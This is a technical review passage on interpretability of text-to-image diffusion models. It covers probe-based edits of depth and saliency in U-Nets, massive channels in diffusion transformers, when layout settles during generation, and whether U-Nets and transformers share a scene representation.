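Chen and colleagues' procedure for the salient object was as follows:

1. They generated a picture and masked its main object with TRACER.
2. They shifted the mask by a random 90 to 120 pixels horizontally, left or right, and by another 90 to 120 pixels vertically. The pictures were 512 pixels wide.
3. They restarted generation with the same prompt and the same initial noise, and paused it at a chosen layer.
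4. They adjusted that layer's activations by gradient descent, with the probe's weights frozen, until the probe predicted the shifted mask.
5. They put the adjusted activations back and resumed generation, repeating the adjustment at each chosen layer and step.
6. They masked the object in the new picture with TRACER and compared the result with the shifted mask.

They edited the decoder's self-attention layers during the first five of 15 steps. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map, filled the empty margins with its edge values, and edited all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps. They applied five random shifts to each of the 371 test pictures, for a total of 1,855 edits per property.

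| Property | Measure | Without an edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient object | Median Dice, higher is better | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth | Median RMSE, lower is better | 1.02 | 0.63 |

The scores without an edit compare the shifted target with the original picture. The Dice score starts as high as 0.46 because a large object still overlaps its own shifted mask. For a square object with sides of s pixels, shifted by d pixels in both directions,

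Dice = (1 − d/s)²

if the object stays within the frame. With d = 105, a score of 0.46 corresponds to a square of about 326 pixels. For the same square, a score of 0.69 corresponds to a miss of about 55 pixels in each direction instead of 105. On this rough reading, the typical object moved about halfway to its target. It may have moved further, since changes in its shape and TRACER's own errors also lower the score.

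The depth result is similar. The edit reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.63. Predicting the same depth everywhere would give an error of about 1.02, and the probes' average error when reading depth from the decoder was 0.47, so the edited pictures followed their targets fairly well.

In a preliminary study, editing early in generation was enough. Editing saliency for more than five steps or depth for more than three made almost no further difference, and late edits could not effectively move an object.

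### Did the edits change only depth and saliency?

For a linear depth probe, the gradient at each position is e·w, where e is a single number that depends on the error there. Ordinary gradient descent would therefore move the activations only along w. But Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each channel's gradient by a running estimate of its size. The size of w_i cancels, and only its sign remains:

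Δz ∝ (sign w₁, sign w₂, …, sign w_c)

Apart from the effect of a small constant in Adam's formula, the edit moves every channel by the same amount, including channels that the probe almost ignores. If the probe's weights w follow a bell curve, the cosine between the edit and w is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so 36% of the edit's squared length lies outside the direction that the probe reads. The same applies to saliency, with w replaced by the difference between the probe's two columns of weights. In both cases, some of the effect on the picture could come from the part of the edit outside that direction.

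The smallest edit that makes a linear probe predict a target depth d* needs no optimiser:

Δz = (d* − w·z) · w / ‖w‖²

Even this edit could change more than depth, because the probe's direction may also encode properties that correlate with depth. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth values to another part of the target map and then made the copy progressively more distant. The U-Net drew a second object there, which receded as the target depth increased and in some pictures also became blurred. The direction may therefore represent focus as well as distance, and MiDaS may in turn estimate blurred objects as more distant.

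Making one object recede is a more specific test of control over distance than the main depth experiment. In the main experiment, the U-Net can match a shifted depth map by drawing the same scene further to one side, which shows control over position more than over depth. But Chen and colleagues had to draw the targets for the receding object by hand, and they give only example pictures. They also shrank the object in the target map to respect perspective, so the target partly specified its smaller size in the picture.

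The scoring is also a weakness, because TRACER and MiDaS produced both the labels for the probes and the scores for the edited pictures. An edit could change only a shortcut that MiDaS relies on and still score as a success. This matters less for saliency, since the motorbike visibly moves across the road in Chen and colleagues' sequence of edited pictures. A second depth estimator or human judges would make the depth result more convincing.

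The comparison also lacks an edit of the same size in a random direction. Random changes are unlikely to reproduce a particular target mask, but a strong disturbance in one region early in generation might attract an object whatever its direction. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) uses a suitable control on a vision transformer that does not generate images. It removes the depth direction from every activation vector h,

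h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, with ŵ = w/‖w‖

and repeats the removal with 10 random directions. If the depth direction matters in particular, removing it should do far more damage.

Chen and colleagues' edits show that the U-Net responds to changes in its activations, but not that it normally depends on the direction they edited. Removing that direction tests for dependence. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) likewise distinguishes steering an output by adding to the activations from testing dependence by projecting out what a probe reads. Another U-Net experiment could remove the depth direction throughout generation and test whether rooms lose their coherent perspective.

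### Steering layout in a transformer

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, come closest to a layout intervention in a diffusion transformer. They did not train a probe. Instead, they replaced the feed-forward layers in the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that needs only four steps, with transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network that imitates a layer's output while using only a few of its units at a time, which makes it easier to tell what each unit responds to. They call these units features. Multiplying the activation z_i of one feature by α changes the layer's output by

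(α − 1) · z_i · f_i

where f_i is the vector that the feature contributes.

For each effect they studied, they looked for a matching feature, traced the earlier features that fed into it and formed a hypothesis about the mechanism. They then scaled the features during generation and judged the final picture. In one case study, they used this method to control where objects appear.

This suggests that researchers can steer a transformer's layout through its activations, but it does not repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment in a transformer. The features come from a transcoder trained to imitate a layer, not from a probe for depth or saliency. Each edit also scales a feature by the same factor at every position, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted a separate change at each position to a shifted mask or depth map.

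*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) also edits image tokens, but not to move objects. It adds feature vectors to a chosen rectangle of tokens at layer 18 of the FLUX.1 transformer. The edits often produced the expected appearance, but only if the prompt was compatible. For example, a feature for anime style affected a cartoon but not a picture of a person. Editing the first five of seven steps worked, while editing all seven caused visible artefacts. The same method could add a depth probe's direction to one part of the picture.

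*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a layout test for a U-Net that would suit such an experiment. The aim is to confine an object to one quadrant by strengthening the object's feature there and setting that feature to zero elsewhere. A fixed strength did not work equally well for all objects, so the method scales each edit to the size of the feature vector at that position.

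### Massive channels and the content of a picture

Most interventions in transformers have targeted massive channels, whose values are far larger than those of other channels at every position. In October 2025, Gan and colleagues set these channels to zero in a single block of Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and ran the remaining blocks normally. Textures, eyes and hair deteriorated, but the objects, colours and overall layout stayed largely the same.

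In automatic comparisons with the originals, the edited pictures won 51.2% and 46.2% of the time on two measures of how well a picture matches its prompt, but only 2.8% and 7.8% of the time on two measures of visual quality. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels had almost no visible effect.

The evidence for the claim about layout is mainly example pictures. Prompt matching is a poor test of layout, because a dog on the left and a dog on the right match "a dog" equally well. Comparing depth maps and object masks before and after the edit would be more informative.

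The control isn't well matched either, since zeroing a massive channel is a much larger change. It also rescales all the other channels, because layer normalisation divides each token by its standard deviation. For example, if a token has a squared length of 2,200, of which 1,980 comes from the massive channel, zeroing that channel reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 3.2. The next layer then receives every other channel about 3.2 times larger. The loss of detail could come from this rescaling instead of from losing the information in the massive channel. Replacing the channel with its average over the image would separate the two explanations, because this removes the channel's spatial pattern but keeps most of its size.

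Gan and colleagues' own method for improving pictures suggests that the edit may affect content too. At each step, they push the normal prediction v away from the prediction v_m of the network with zeroed massive channels:

v̂ = v + s(v − v_m)

where s sets the strength. This raised one prompt-matching score from 66.7 to 76.5 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 57.6 to 80.6 for FLUX, without the usual guidance that strengthens the influence of the prompt. If v and v_m differed only in fine detail, such large gains would be surprising, although sharper objects may simply be easier for the scoring network to recognise. With the usual guidance, the scores fell slightly.

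In May 2026, Turri and colleagues reported that massive channels carry the content of a picture. They generated two pictures from the same initial noise but different prompts. While generating the second, they replaced some of its channels with those from the first, only in the area covered by the first picture's subject. The result combined elements of both prompts, and the transferred subject usually fitted the lighting and perspective of its new scene.

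These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups changed very different numbers of channels. Gan and colleagues zeroed one or two channels in one block. Turri and colleagues preferred to transfer 1,024 image channels in the middle third of the blocks at every step. In FLUX.1, that is a third of all channels, and nearly all of them don't meet Gan and colleagues' definition of massive. Turri and colleagues also found that transferring fewer channels kept the result closer to the second picture. The findings would truly conflict if exchanging only FLUX's two massive channels were enough to transfer the subject.

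Turri and colleagues also compared different sets of channels, and their results further weaken the link with massive activations. The table shows how well the combined picture preserved both originals, measured as the product of its similarities to each. All the transfers used 1,024 channels and the same kind of mask.

| Model | Largest channels | Random channels | Smallest channels |
|---|---|---|---|
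| FLUX.1-schnell | 20.1 | 14.8 | 18.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| SANA1.5 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The largest channels have a decisive advantage only in Qwen-Image. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, the choice of channels makes almost no difference, so content must be spread widely across them. The mask mattered more for FLUX.1-schnell, where removing it lowered the score from 20.1 to 3.0.

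Turri and colleagues also zeroed the largest channels at every layer and step, and both image quality and agreement with the prompt collapsed. The milder result from a single block is consistent with this, since later blocks can partly rebuild a channel removed in one block but not one removed everywhere. Neither study tests whether the network uses the spatial pattern in the massive channels to determine where things go in the image.

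### When layout settles

An edit to layout has to come early in denoising, before the layout is fixed. In *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026), the coarsest structure in FLUX.1-dev's pictures settled first, while noise still made up more than 95% of the input. The finest structure settled only after noise fell below 87%. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were fixed at about 97% noise, and the orb in her hand appeared by about 90%. Later steps added detail without changing the composition. Structure also settled from coarse to fine in Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

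Large-image models spend many of their steps at these high noise levels. With the timestep shift that Stable Diffusion 3 uses for its largest images, the noise level falls to 0.97, 0.95 and 0.87 after about 8%, 14% and 31% of evenly spaced steps. *CAST* (2026) reports similar figures from decoding the network's estimate of the clean picture at each step and measuring how well it matches the prompt. The match stopped improving rapidly after about 11% of generation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. The score doesn't measure layout, but the decoded estimates already showed the main composition by then.

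U-Nets and diffusion transformers appear to settle an image's layout at about the same stage of generation. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) displays the main directions of variation in the activations as colours. In the middle blocks of Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, the main objects and their arrangement were stable within the first 30% of generation. Stable Diffusion 2's U-Net reached a similar point after 20 to 30%. These are example pictures, so they can't show a small difference between the architectures.

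The prompt's influence also fades early in FLUX.1-schnell. Mazur and colleagues traced which earlier features contributed to a chosen image feature, and found that the text tokens' share fell from 89.9% at the first of four steps to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text tokens still contributed over a third at the end, so the best time for an edit depends on the model.

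The initial noise determines part of the layout. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* splits the noise into a coarse part (the averages of 2×2 blocks) and a fine remainder. Replacing the fine part preserved the composition in all four models tested, while replacing the coarse part destroyed it. Chen and colleagues were therefore right to keep the noise the same before and after an edit. But this also meant that their edits had to overcome the layout the noise favoured, which may be one reason objects moved only part of the way.

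Coordination across the whole picture matters for longer in DiT-XL. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) replaced the network during part of generation with a denoiser that works only on local regions. This did the most damage in a window centred near t = 0.4 and much less outside it. The result suggests that an edit in that window could still affect how distant parts of the picture fit together, although it does not measure when objects take their positions.

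### Repeating the experiment on a transformer

A fair repeat would begin by training linear probes for depth and saliency at every block and at several noise levels, since no one has published a map of where either is easiest to read in a text-to-image transformer. The best block for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it, because later blocks may undo an early edit and few blocks remain to act on a late one. It would therefore make sense to edit one block at a time before editing a group.

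A repeat of the experiment would also have to specify where in the block to make the edit. Chen and colleagues changed the output of self-attention layers. In a DiT, AdaLN multiplies that output by a factor α before it is added to the running total, so the edit would have little effect in channels where α is small. Editing the running total directly avoids this, and the edit persists into later blocks. However, the massive channels inflate the standard deviation used in the next normalisation, which shrinks the edit. The smallest edit along w, with the massive channels held fixed, would be easier to interpret than one fitted with Adam.

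Copying Chen and colleagues' "first five of 15 steps" in a flow-matching transformer would not reproduce their noise levels. At their step 5, the noise is probably about three times as strong as the image, which corresponds to t = 0.75 in a flow-matching model. With the shift used for large images, a transformer reaches that level halfway through generation, well after the image's coarse layout has settled. The edits should therefore start at the first step, and the probes need training data at noise levels above 0.95. Researchers could then extend the edits until further steps make no difference, as Chen and colleagues did. If a model makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, researchers also need to state whether they edit both.

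The biggest difference from the U-Net is how the model handles text tokens. In Stable Diffusion v1, the prompt vectors stay the same while the image activations change. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens influence each other in every joint block, so an edit to the image tokens soon changes the text tokens too. The text tokens can also pull the image back towards the original layout, especially if the prompt mentions a position. *SHIFT* (2026) steers FLUX-type models entirely through the text tokens, with a separate adjustment for each token, which confirms that changing them can strongly affect the image.

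The main experiment should edit only the image tokens and use prompts that don't mention position. A second run could make the same edit but, after each block, restore the text tokens to their values from the unedited generation. If the object still moves, the effect doesn't depend on changes in the text tokens. If it moves only when the text tokens are free to change, the text tokens carry part of the layout, and a probe on the image tokens alone would miss that part.

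## Do U-Nets and transformers share one scene representation?

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of the internal features of a U-Net generator and a transformer generator. Researchers can read some of the same properties from both kinds of network, which also turn the same noise into similar pictures when trained on the same data. Both findings could hold even if the networks represent a scene very differently. The best-known models also differ in much more than architecture.

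### Five claims of increasing strength

To say that two networks share a representation of depth, for example, can mean any of the following.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Researchers can decode the property from both networks. | Some probe predicts it from both, and does better than controls such as random weights, the latent alone or position alone. |
| Equally simple tools can decode it. | Linear probes get similar scores on the same images and labels. |
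| It is easiest to read at comparable noise levels and relative depths. | A search covers every layer of both networks at equal noise-to-image ratios. |
| One network's features map linearly onto the other's. | A linear map fitted on some images predicts the other network's features on new ones. |
| The property plays the same causal role. | Matching edits to the two networks' activations change their pictures in the same way. |

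The order is only rough, since two networks could use depth in the same way but compute it at different layers. But a linear map between the features is clearly a stronger claim than linear readability. Let F_U be the U-Net's feature vector at some position, F_T the transformer's, and A a matrix with F_T ≈ A·F_U. For any linear probe w on the transformer,

w·F_T ≈ (Aᵀw)·F_U

so Aᵀw is an equivalent probe on the U-Net. The reverse doesn't hold. Each network could have its own depth direction and the rest of their features could be unrelated.

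A map that fits well on average can still lose depth information. If depth accounts for 1% of the variation in the transformer's features, a map that explains 95% of that variation may miss depth completely. Massive channels make this more likely because they can dominate the fit. A sensible check would therefore be to apply AdaLN first, then train a depth probe w on the transformer and test Aᵀw on the U-Net.

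The same matrix, A, can be used to test causal role. An edit Δ to the U-Net's activations corresponds to an edit A·Δ to the transformer's activations. If Δ moves the object in the U-Net's picture, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, A·Δ should move the object in the transformer's picture.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different architectures, objectives and training data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a shared scene representation. They argue that few representations suit many tasks at once, that larger models are better able to find the best one, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. If they are right, a U-Net and a transformer that both generate convincing photographs should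 represent scenes in increasingly similar ways, because both training sets depict the same kind of world.

Their main evidence on vision is a comparison of 78 models. For each image i, they found the k images with the most similar features in model A and in model B, then measured the overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

alignment = (1/n) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Models that did well on a range of other tasks agreed with each other more than weak models did. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, though the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment or large differences. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

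This evidence has limited relevance to diffusion features. Huh and colleagues sort the trained vision models into classifiers, contrastive models, masked autoencoders and versions of CLIP, with no category for diffusion models. Their measure also uses one vector per image, so two networks could match perfectly on which photographs are alike and still represent the distances within a photograph differently. A test of scene geometry would have to compare individual positions from many photographs instead of whole photographs.

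### How similarity scores can mislead

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size can inflate its similarity to others. This affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common measures. If X and Y hold the two networks' features for the same n images, with each channel's mean subtracted, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

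where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Unrelated features don't score zero. If all channels are independent and have equal variance, the expected score for networks with d_X and d_Y channels is roughly

√( d_X · d_Y / ((n + d_X)(n + d_Y)) )

With 1,000 images, a 1,280-channel U-Net layer would score about 0.55 against a 1,152-channel block of DiT-XL/2 and 0.65 against a 3,072-channel block of FLUX, even if all three were unrelated. The U-Net would seem to have more in common with FLUX only because the FLUX block has more channels. Channels in real networks are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

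Searching for the best-matching layers inflates the score further, because the maximum of more scores tends to be higher by chance. Comparing the 16 self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1 with every transformer block gives 448 pairs for DiT-XL/2 and 912 for FLUX.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the images in one network's features, which destroys any real relationship between the networks, and recomputing the score each time. A high percentile of the shuffled scores becomes the new zero. If the original score was the maximum over many layer pairs, they repeat the search over layer pairs for each shuffle. After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian"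 hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such studies disagree partly because they use different criteria for alignment, and that these criteria form a single ordered structure. The choice of criterion also matters when comparing U-Nets with transformers. Point matching is a nearest-neighbour search, so if a U-Net and a transformer agreed on neighbours, there would be some reason to expect similar matches from them. There would be much less reason to expect a linear map between their features or a common direction for depth.

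Architecture can also affect a similarity score directly. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so their shared design accounted for much of the similarity. A U-Net and a transformer differ in design, which could instead lower the score and hide a real similarity in what they have learned. Any comparison should therefore also score both networks with random weights.

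*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical problem that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two networks represent the same thing. Even a well-calibrated similarity score does not solve this problem. For example, two generators might group the same patches together because both track height in the picture instead of depth. Similarity studies therefore need controls for position, colour and edges as much as probing studies do.

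### The nearest existing measurements

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used CKA to compare transformers and convolutional networks trained for image recognition. The transformers' layers resembled each other from bottom to top, while the convolutional networks' layers formed distinct stages. Many of the lower convolutional layers matched only the lowest few transformer layers. If generators behave similarly, we have little reason to expect scene depth to be easiest to read halfway through both U-Nets and diffusion transformers.

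Long skip connections seem to account for part of such differences. *All are Worth Words* (2022), which introduced U-ViT, compares the blocks of diffusion transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs. Without long skip connections, neighbouring blocks had similar features. When the network concatenated early activations with later ones, as a U-Net does, neighbouring blocks became much less alike. Adding the early activations to the later ones had no such effect. Long skip connections can therefore change how features differ between blocks, even when every block is a transformer block.

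Stitching is a more demanding test than CKA. Researchers take the first i layers of network f, add a small connecting layer h and continue with the layers of network g after layer j:

F = g_{>j} ∘ h ∘ f_{≤i}

If h is affine and both networks stay frozen, a good result shows that g can use f's features once h has transformed them. Skip connections complicate this for U-Nets because they carry encoder activations past the cut, so feeding a U-Net's features into a transformer's later blocks would be easier than the reverse.

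*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) connects the early layers of a diffusion transformer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, to the later layers of a network that scores finished pictures, such as CLIP. For each pair of layers, it fits a linear map from the generator's features for a noisy picture to the scorer's features for the clean one, then chooses the pair with the smallest error. Further training adjusts both the connecting layer and the rest of the scorer. The stitched models keep the scorer's benchmark performance, so the generators' features contain the information needed for scoring. But because the scorer's layers also change, the result doesn't show that a linear map alone would be enough. The initial linear fit could be run between a U-Net and a transformer with little modification.

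Sparse autoencoders can help find individual features that two networks share. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trained them separately on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net, and FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer, and used the learned features to edit images from both. Because each network had its own dictionary of features, the edits don't show whether the two networks share features. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits one dictionary to all the attention blocks and noise levels of a U-Net, and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits one to several vision models at once. Combining these methods would give a single dictionary for a U-Net and a transformer, and researchers could then count how many of its features respond to the same patches in both.

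### Similar pictures from the same noise

The outputs of the two architectures are easier to compare, and they often match. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same starting noise to different models trained on CIFAR-10 and used deterministic samplers. They counted two pictures as matching if a copy-detection network scored their similarity above 0.6. Among seven models, including U-Nets and the transformer U-ViT, even the least similar pair produced matching pictures about 70% of the time.

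Shared features aren't needed to explain this agreement. With such a sampler, the final picture depends only on the noise and the network's predictions. The best prediction for a noisy input x_t is the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, E[x_0 | x_t], which depends on the data and not on the architecture. Two networks that approximate this average well will produce nearly the same picture, however they compute it.

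Much of the agreement doesn't even require a deep network. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, split a dataset of faces into two halves of 30,000 pictures and trained a convolutional U-Net and a DiT on each half. All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise. So did a formula that uses only the average face μ and the covariance Σ of the pixels:

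x_0 = μ + Σ^{1/2} (Σ + σ_T² I)^{−1/2} (x_T − μ)

where x_T is the starting noise and σ_T its strength. This formula contains no objects, surfaces or distances. The U-Net and the DiT also capture finer structure that it misses, but their rough agreement is weak evidence of a common scene representation.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found that agreement between U-Nets and transformers dropped considerably when the models filled in a missing part of a picture, though models of the same type still agreed with each other. They offer two possible reasons. The first is that their method depends on the derivative of the network's prediction with respect to its input. Two functions can have nearly equal values but different derivatives, so the networks may respond differently to small changes. The second is that filling in a picture gives the networks inputs unlike those they saw in training.

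### Does FLUX already resemble DINOv2?

A point-matching result has encouraged the idea that large generators converge with recognition networks. Gan and colleagues combined DINOv2's features with those of their diffusion transformers. This improved matching on SPair-71k a great deal for Stable Diffusion 3.5 but hardly at all for FLUX. They infer that FLUX's features already align closely with DINOv2's. They suggest the alignment may come from larger models and longer training, for which they cite *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), or from overlap in training data.

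Their other results don't fit this explanation well. The table gives PCK at a threshold of 0.10, without and with DINOv2.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Gain | FLUX | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPair-71k, per point | 64.6 → 72.2 | 7.6 | 67.1 → 67.6 | 0.5 |
| SPair-71k, per image | 61.2 → 67.4 | 6.2 | 64.0 → 66.0 | 2.0 |
| AP-10K, same species | 63.3 → 71.3 | 8.0 | 62.2 → 68.8 | 6.6 |
| AP-10K, different species | 60.2 → 69.4 | 9.2 | 61.7 → 67.1 | 5.4 |
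| AP-10K, different families | 47.9 → 56.7 | 8.8 | 48.9 → 55.6 | 6.7 |

Adding DINOv2 features to FLUX improves its results on AP-10K by five to seven points, which suggests that DINOv2 provides information FLUX lacks. The overall gain on SPair-71k is small. AP-10K contains only animals, but that does not fully explain the difference, because FLUX's average gain on the six animal categories of SPair-71k is about zero. Some SPair-71k categories changed more than the overall result. FLUX gained 4.7 points on chairs and lost 3.8 on televisions, where DINOv2 does badly.

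The way Gan and colleagues combined the features may explain some of this. They reduced the transformer's features to 1,280 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and appended DINOv2's features. *A Tale of Two Features* scaled the two parts to equal length, but Gan and colleagues don't mention doing so. Without scaling, if the transformer's part were five times as long as DINOv2's, DINOv2 would contribute 1/(1 + 5²), or about 4%, of the weight in the cosine similarity. Adding DINOv2 could therefore affect Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX very differently if their features differ in length.

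PCA could also change the scores by itself. It discards more dimensions from FLUX, the wider model, than from Stable Diffusion 3.5. It normally subtracts the mean too, which could improve matching by removing whatever the patches still share. Measuring the scores after PCA but before adding DINOv2 would separate these effects from DINOv2's.

A better test of redundancy is to count how often FLUX and DINOv2 make the same mistakes, as *A Tale of Two Features* did for Stable Diffusion's U-Net. If they failed on mostly the same points, the case for redundancy would be much stronger. Even then, the result would be weak evidence that the transformer architecture was responsible. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is also a transformer trained by flow matching, so a resemblance to DINOv2 found only in FLUX would have to come from something else, such as FLUX's size or training data.

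### What differs besides architecture

The models that researchers compare most often differ in almost every respect that could affect their features.

| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | U-Net | Transformer | Transformer with joint text and image attention | Transformer with double- and single-stream blocks |
| Training objective | Classic noising | Classic noising | Flow matching | Flow matching |
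| Training data | LAION | ImageNet, then smaller curated sets | Large filtered collection | Not published |
| Captions | Text from web pages | Mostly machine-written | Half original, half machine-written | Not published |
| Latent channels | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Parameters | 0.9 billion | 0.6 billion | 2 billion (8 billion for 3.5 Large) | 12 billion |
| Distillation | None | None | None | Trained to imitate the guided output of FLUX.1 Pro |

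The captions used in training may affect how a network represents a scene. Machine-written captions are more likely than web captions to mention that a dog is lying in front of a sofa, so training on them may encourage a network to represent where things are. Distillation, in which one network learns from another's output, could also change the features even if the architecture stays the same.

PixArt-α is the closest transformer in the table to Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the two differ in data and captions, which could mask an effect of architecture in either direction.

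### Pairs that isolate one factor

Some existing pairs of models allow cleaner comparisons. To isolate the training objective in a U-Net, researchers could use the method that Schusterbauer, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Diff2Flow*, which converts Stable Diffusion to flow matching. If the diffusion model's input is x = α·x_0 + σ·ε, the flow-matching input with the same noise-to-image ratio is

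z_t = x / (α + σ)

The method converts each flow-matching input back into the form the U-Net was trained on, runs the U-Net, and calculates the velocity from its prediction. The conversion therefore leaves the U-Net's activations unchanged, and only later training with the flow-matching loss can alter them.

A useful experiment would probe the U-Net for depth before and after this training. It would need a control model trained for equally long on the same images with the original loss, because any further training could change the score. Schusterbauer and colleagues already compare both kinds of training, but they judge the models by their pictures and depth maps. If the probe scores barely differed, this would show that a trained U-Net's features survive the switch to flow matching, though a U-Net trained by flow matching from the start could still learn different features.

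Comparing DiT with SiT isolates the effect of the training objective, because the two share a transformer architecture and are usually trained on ImageNet with the same autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues make this kind of comparison in their layer maps.

Isolating the effect of architecture is harder. *U-REPA* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close by comparing SiT with a U-shaped version that shrinks the grid in the middle and has long skip connections. Both versions use the same data, objective and autoencoder, and nearly the same amount of compute, but the U-shaped one also has a different position encoding, different feed-forward layers and more parameters. Since both consist of transformer blocks, the comparison tests the effect of the U shape, not of convolutions.

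Tian and colleagues trained both the U-shaped network and the standard one to imitate DINOv2's features. Average similarity to DINOv2 levelled off at about 0.60 in the U-shaped network but rose to around 0.63 in the standard one. They attribute the gap to architectural incompatibility, but it may have a simpler cause. The U-shaped network's features came from an 8×8 grid and had to be enlarged to match DINOv2's 16×16 grid, which blurs differences between neighbouring patches.

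The best layer for this training also differed between the architectures. The original recipe for a standard transformer uses block 8, which is 29% of the way through the largest SiT. In the largest U-shaped network, block 18 of 36 worked best, with an FID of 6.25 compared with 9.35 for block 8 (lower is better). This is some evidence against the same information sitting at the same relative depth in both architectures, although the best place to add information during training may not be the best place to read it.

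The four networks that Wang and colleagues trained on faces may be the most useful of all. They include a convolutional U-Net and a DiT trained with the same objective on the same pictures. There are two of each, so one can compare the similarity between a U-Net and a DiT with the similarity between two U-Nets trained on different pictures. Small pictures of faces are a poor test of room-scale depth, but they would be adequate for probing which way a head is facing.

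### Scene information from another network

Some recent generators get part of their representation directly from a recognition network. The REPA method, from *Representation Alignment for Generation*, adds a second goal to a diffusion transformer's training. While the transformer processes a noisy picture, a small network h turns its features F_n at each patch n into an imitation of the features y_n that DINOv2 computes from the clean picture:

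L = L_velocity − λ · (1/N) · Σ sim(y_n, h(F_n))

Here sim is usually cosine similarity, N is the number of patches and λ sets the weight of this objective. The method makes training much faster and improves the generated images.

Aligning a transformer with DINOv2, as REPA does, also makes a probe's result hard to interpret. DINOv2's features are rich in depth information, so a transformer that learns to reproduce them is likely to become richer in depth information too. A high depth score would then show that the transformer can absorb what DINOv2 has learned, but would be weak evidence of what transformers learn from generating pictures. REPA also doesn't guarantee that depth becomes linearly readable, because the projection h is nonlinear. This is another reason to compare each aligned model with an otherwise identical one trained without alignment.

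A representation autoencoder replaces the usual encoder with a frozen recognition network such as DINOv2 and trains a decoder to turn that network's features back into pixels. The diffusion transformer then generates those features instead of ordinary latents, so depth may already be readable from its input. In Orbis 2, for example, most of the linearly readable depth came from the DINOv2-like latents. Probing the clean and noisy latents is therefore an essential control for such models.

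A common teacher would also bias a direct comparison between architectures. If a U-Net and a transformer both learn to imitate DINOv2, their features will probably become more similar, which would raise their similarity score even if the architectures don't converge without the teacher. To find out what the architectures learn on their own, researchers need pairs trained without a recognition network in either the loss or the autoencoder.
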